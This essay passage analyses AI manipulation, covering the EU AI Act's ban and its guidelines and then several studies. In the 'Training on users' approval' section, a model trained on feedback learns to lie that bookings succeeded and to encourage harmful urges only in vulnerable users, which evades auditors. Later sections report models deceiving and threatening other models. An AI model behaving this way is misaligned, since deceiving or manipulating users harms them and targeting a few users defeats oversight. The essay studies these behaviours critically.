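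The Commission's guidelines fill these gaps, but their account is partly circular. The Commission suggests that a "material distortion" of behaviour involves coercion, manipulation or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion. It then distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence is open, whether people consent to it, whom it benefits and whether it complies with other laws. Part of the guidance is therefore that a product probably isn't unlawfully manipulative if it is otherwise lawful. The consent criterion is more informative. For example, the Commission doesn't count subliminal language lessons as manipulative if the learner knowingly agrees to them.

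The third condition needs a baseline, since it refers to what people would otherwise have decided. The Commission takes guidance from an EU directive on unfair commercial practices, under which authorities consider how a practice is likely to affect an average consumer. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would replace that directive with a new regulation, so the model for one of the AI Act's central terms may change.

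Franklin and colleagues also objected that the ban covers effects on behaviour but not on preferences. An app that spent years teaching the runner to love medals might not distort any particular decision until much later. The Commission partly meets this objection by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but the ban still applies only if a harmful decision is likely. If preferences were added to the ban, as Franklin and colleagues propose, regulators would have to distinguish the runner's app from one that gets a boy to love reading.

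### Enforcement, and a narrower approach

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Denmark's supervisory authority announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Elsewhere in the EU's rules, the Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among AI's systemic risks, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which also reports that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office that monitors AI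 companies.

The Act's newest bans largely avoid the problem of definition, because an inspector can apply them without a theory of autonomy. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Sunstein recommends a similar strategy for manipulation. He defends a right not to be manipulated, and roughly defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Because a general legal right on those terms could be vague and too broad, he would begin by outlawing particular practices. Companies would then know which practices were illegal, and lawmakers wouldn't have to agree on whether sulking or wearing cologne is manipulative. However, an AI system trained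 to get results may switch to practices that aren't on the list.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. In one, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

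In the therapy conversations, users talked about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users while advising the rest properly. An auditor who examined its conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of the vulnerable ones. This matters for the European ban because the Commission normally considers the average member of the group that a system affects. It lets regulators consider particular individuals when manipulation is personalised, and they would need to do so for a model like this one.

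Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a system can get good ratings from them by harmful means. In effect, they identify manipulation by incentive and harm, two of the four properties that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2023. This approach would miss Irving's lie to Tonya, which does her good, and a guilt trip that gets a bad rating. It may also include influence that isn't manipulative. Many of the therapy users openly wanted encouragement, and a friend who gave it to them would be irresponsible but not obviously manipulative.

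When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. On Noggle's 1996 account, an influencer who sincerely believed the advice was good for the user would not be acting manipulatively. But Williams and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so an evaluator can't rely on it to learn the model's standards. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in practice.

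### What happens to real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They were looking for *situational disempowerment*. On their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not authentic to her values; or
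3. her actions do not fit her values.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, and appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because a user who later regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also fairly coarse. The model came within one step of a human rater on a four-step scale more than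 95% of the time, but a one-step error can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

The definition depends only on the target's condition, so a user misled by an honest mistake counts the same as one who falls for a deliberate lie. This makes the definition better suited to studying harm than blame.

It also differs sharply from the republican view. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation, if she understands it and acts on her own values. By that standard, the slave of a kindly master can be empowered too. The runner who has come to love medals would also count as empowered, if her present values are the ones that matter. Sharma and colleagues mean deep guiding values, not passing preferences, but a love of medals could well be a guiding value.

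In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs. Both findings count against using the target's approval as a test of good influence. The higher ratings also suggest that the incentive in Williams and colleagues' simulations exists among real users.

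### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Ratings of recorded conversations can't establish what an assistant caused. That takes an experiment, and its designers must decide what counts as manipulation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contested. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind dealt with this by counting manipulative tactics and changes of mind separately.

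Researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and asked each for a view on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with about half of these participants and not to deceive the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

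In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. Both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the investment task, the version with manipulative instructions did better on only one of four measures. In the health task, it got more people to switch sides, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards.

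The frequency of manipulative tactics therefore didn't reliably predict their effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The researchers borrow Noggle's idea that manipulation induces a faulty mental state, but counting tactics is a rough way to apply it. An appeal to fear counts as manipulation even if the danger is real, though Noggle would call a fitting appeal non-rational counselling. Leaving out a relevant fact is not one of the eight tactics, so the coach who hides the rival's results would score zero. If manipulation is instead defined as hidden influence, every conversation in the experiment was manipulative, because the model concealed its aim. That includes the conversations in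 which the model had no instruction to manipulate, where 91.2% of its replies contained no tactic.

The changes of mind are also hard to interpret, because people convinced by a good argument are counted the same way as people the model frightened. This is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading rather than to honest advice.

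### AI agents influencing one another

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models influence each other. It defines persuasion as providing information, arguments or framings that the target incorporates into its reasoning, deception as introducing false information, and coercion as threatening and imposing negative consequences. In three of the five settings, one model asked another to approve a proposal that there were good grounds to reject. The table shows how much the approval rate rose, in percentage points, when the first model had instructions to use each kind of influence.

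| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, valid attempts only | Runs with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 57% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | At least 77% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 42% |

Each rise may be partly due to these influencers being able to try again after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. In another setting, two models worked side by side on research, and persuasion made the target 21 percentage points more likely to change direction as the influencer wanted.

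The three kinds of influence were hard to separate. The instructions to persuade forbade making things up, but more than half of those runs contained a false claim. Persuasion worked about as well when the researchers excluded the runs with false claims, so it didn't depend on them. Threats nearly always came with arguments. None of the 71 sentences in approval messages that mentioned the threats or their consequences gave them as a reason to approve. The arguments may have convinced the target by themselves, or the target may have given in to the threats and cited the arguments as a more respectable reason.

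This classification has no separate category for manipulation that is neither deceptive nor coercive. It counts social pressure as persuasion, along with sound argument, so the persuasion figures can't show how often the target responded to good reasons.

The test for deception is also narrow, because a claim counted as false only if the documents in the scenario contradicted it. When the task was to review computer code, influencers often made claims about how people would use the code without any way of knowing whether they were true, and the targets repeated these claims as fact. The documents neither confirmed nor contradicted the claims, so the researchers didn't count them as deception. Klenk's definition would probably include them, since an influencer that asserts whatever might win approval isn't choosing its claims to show the target what reasons there are.
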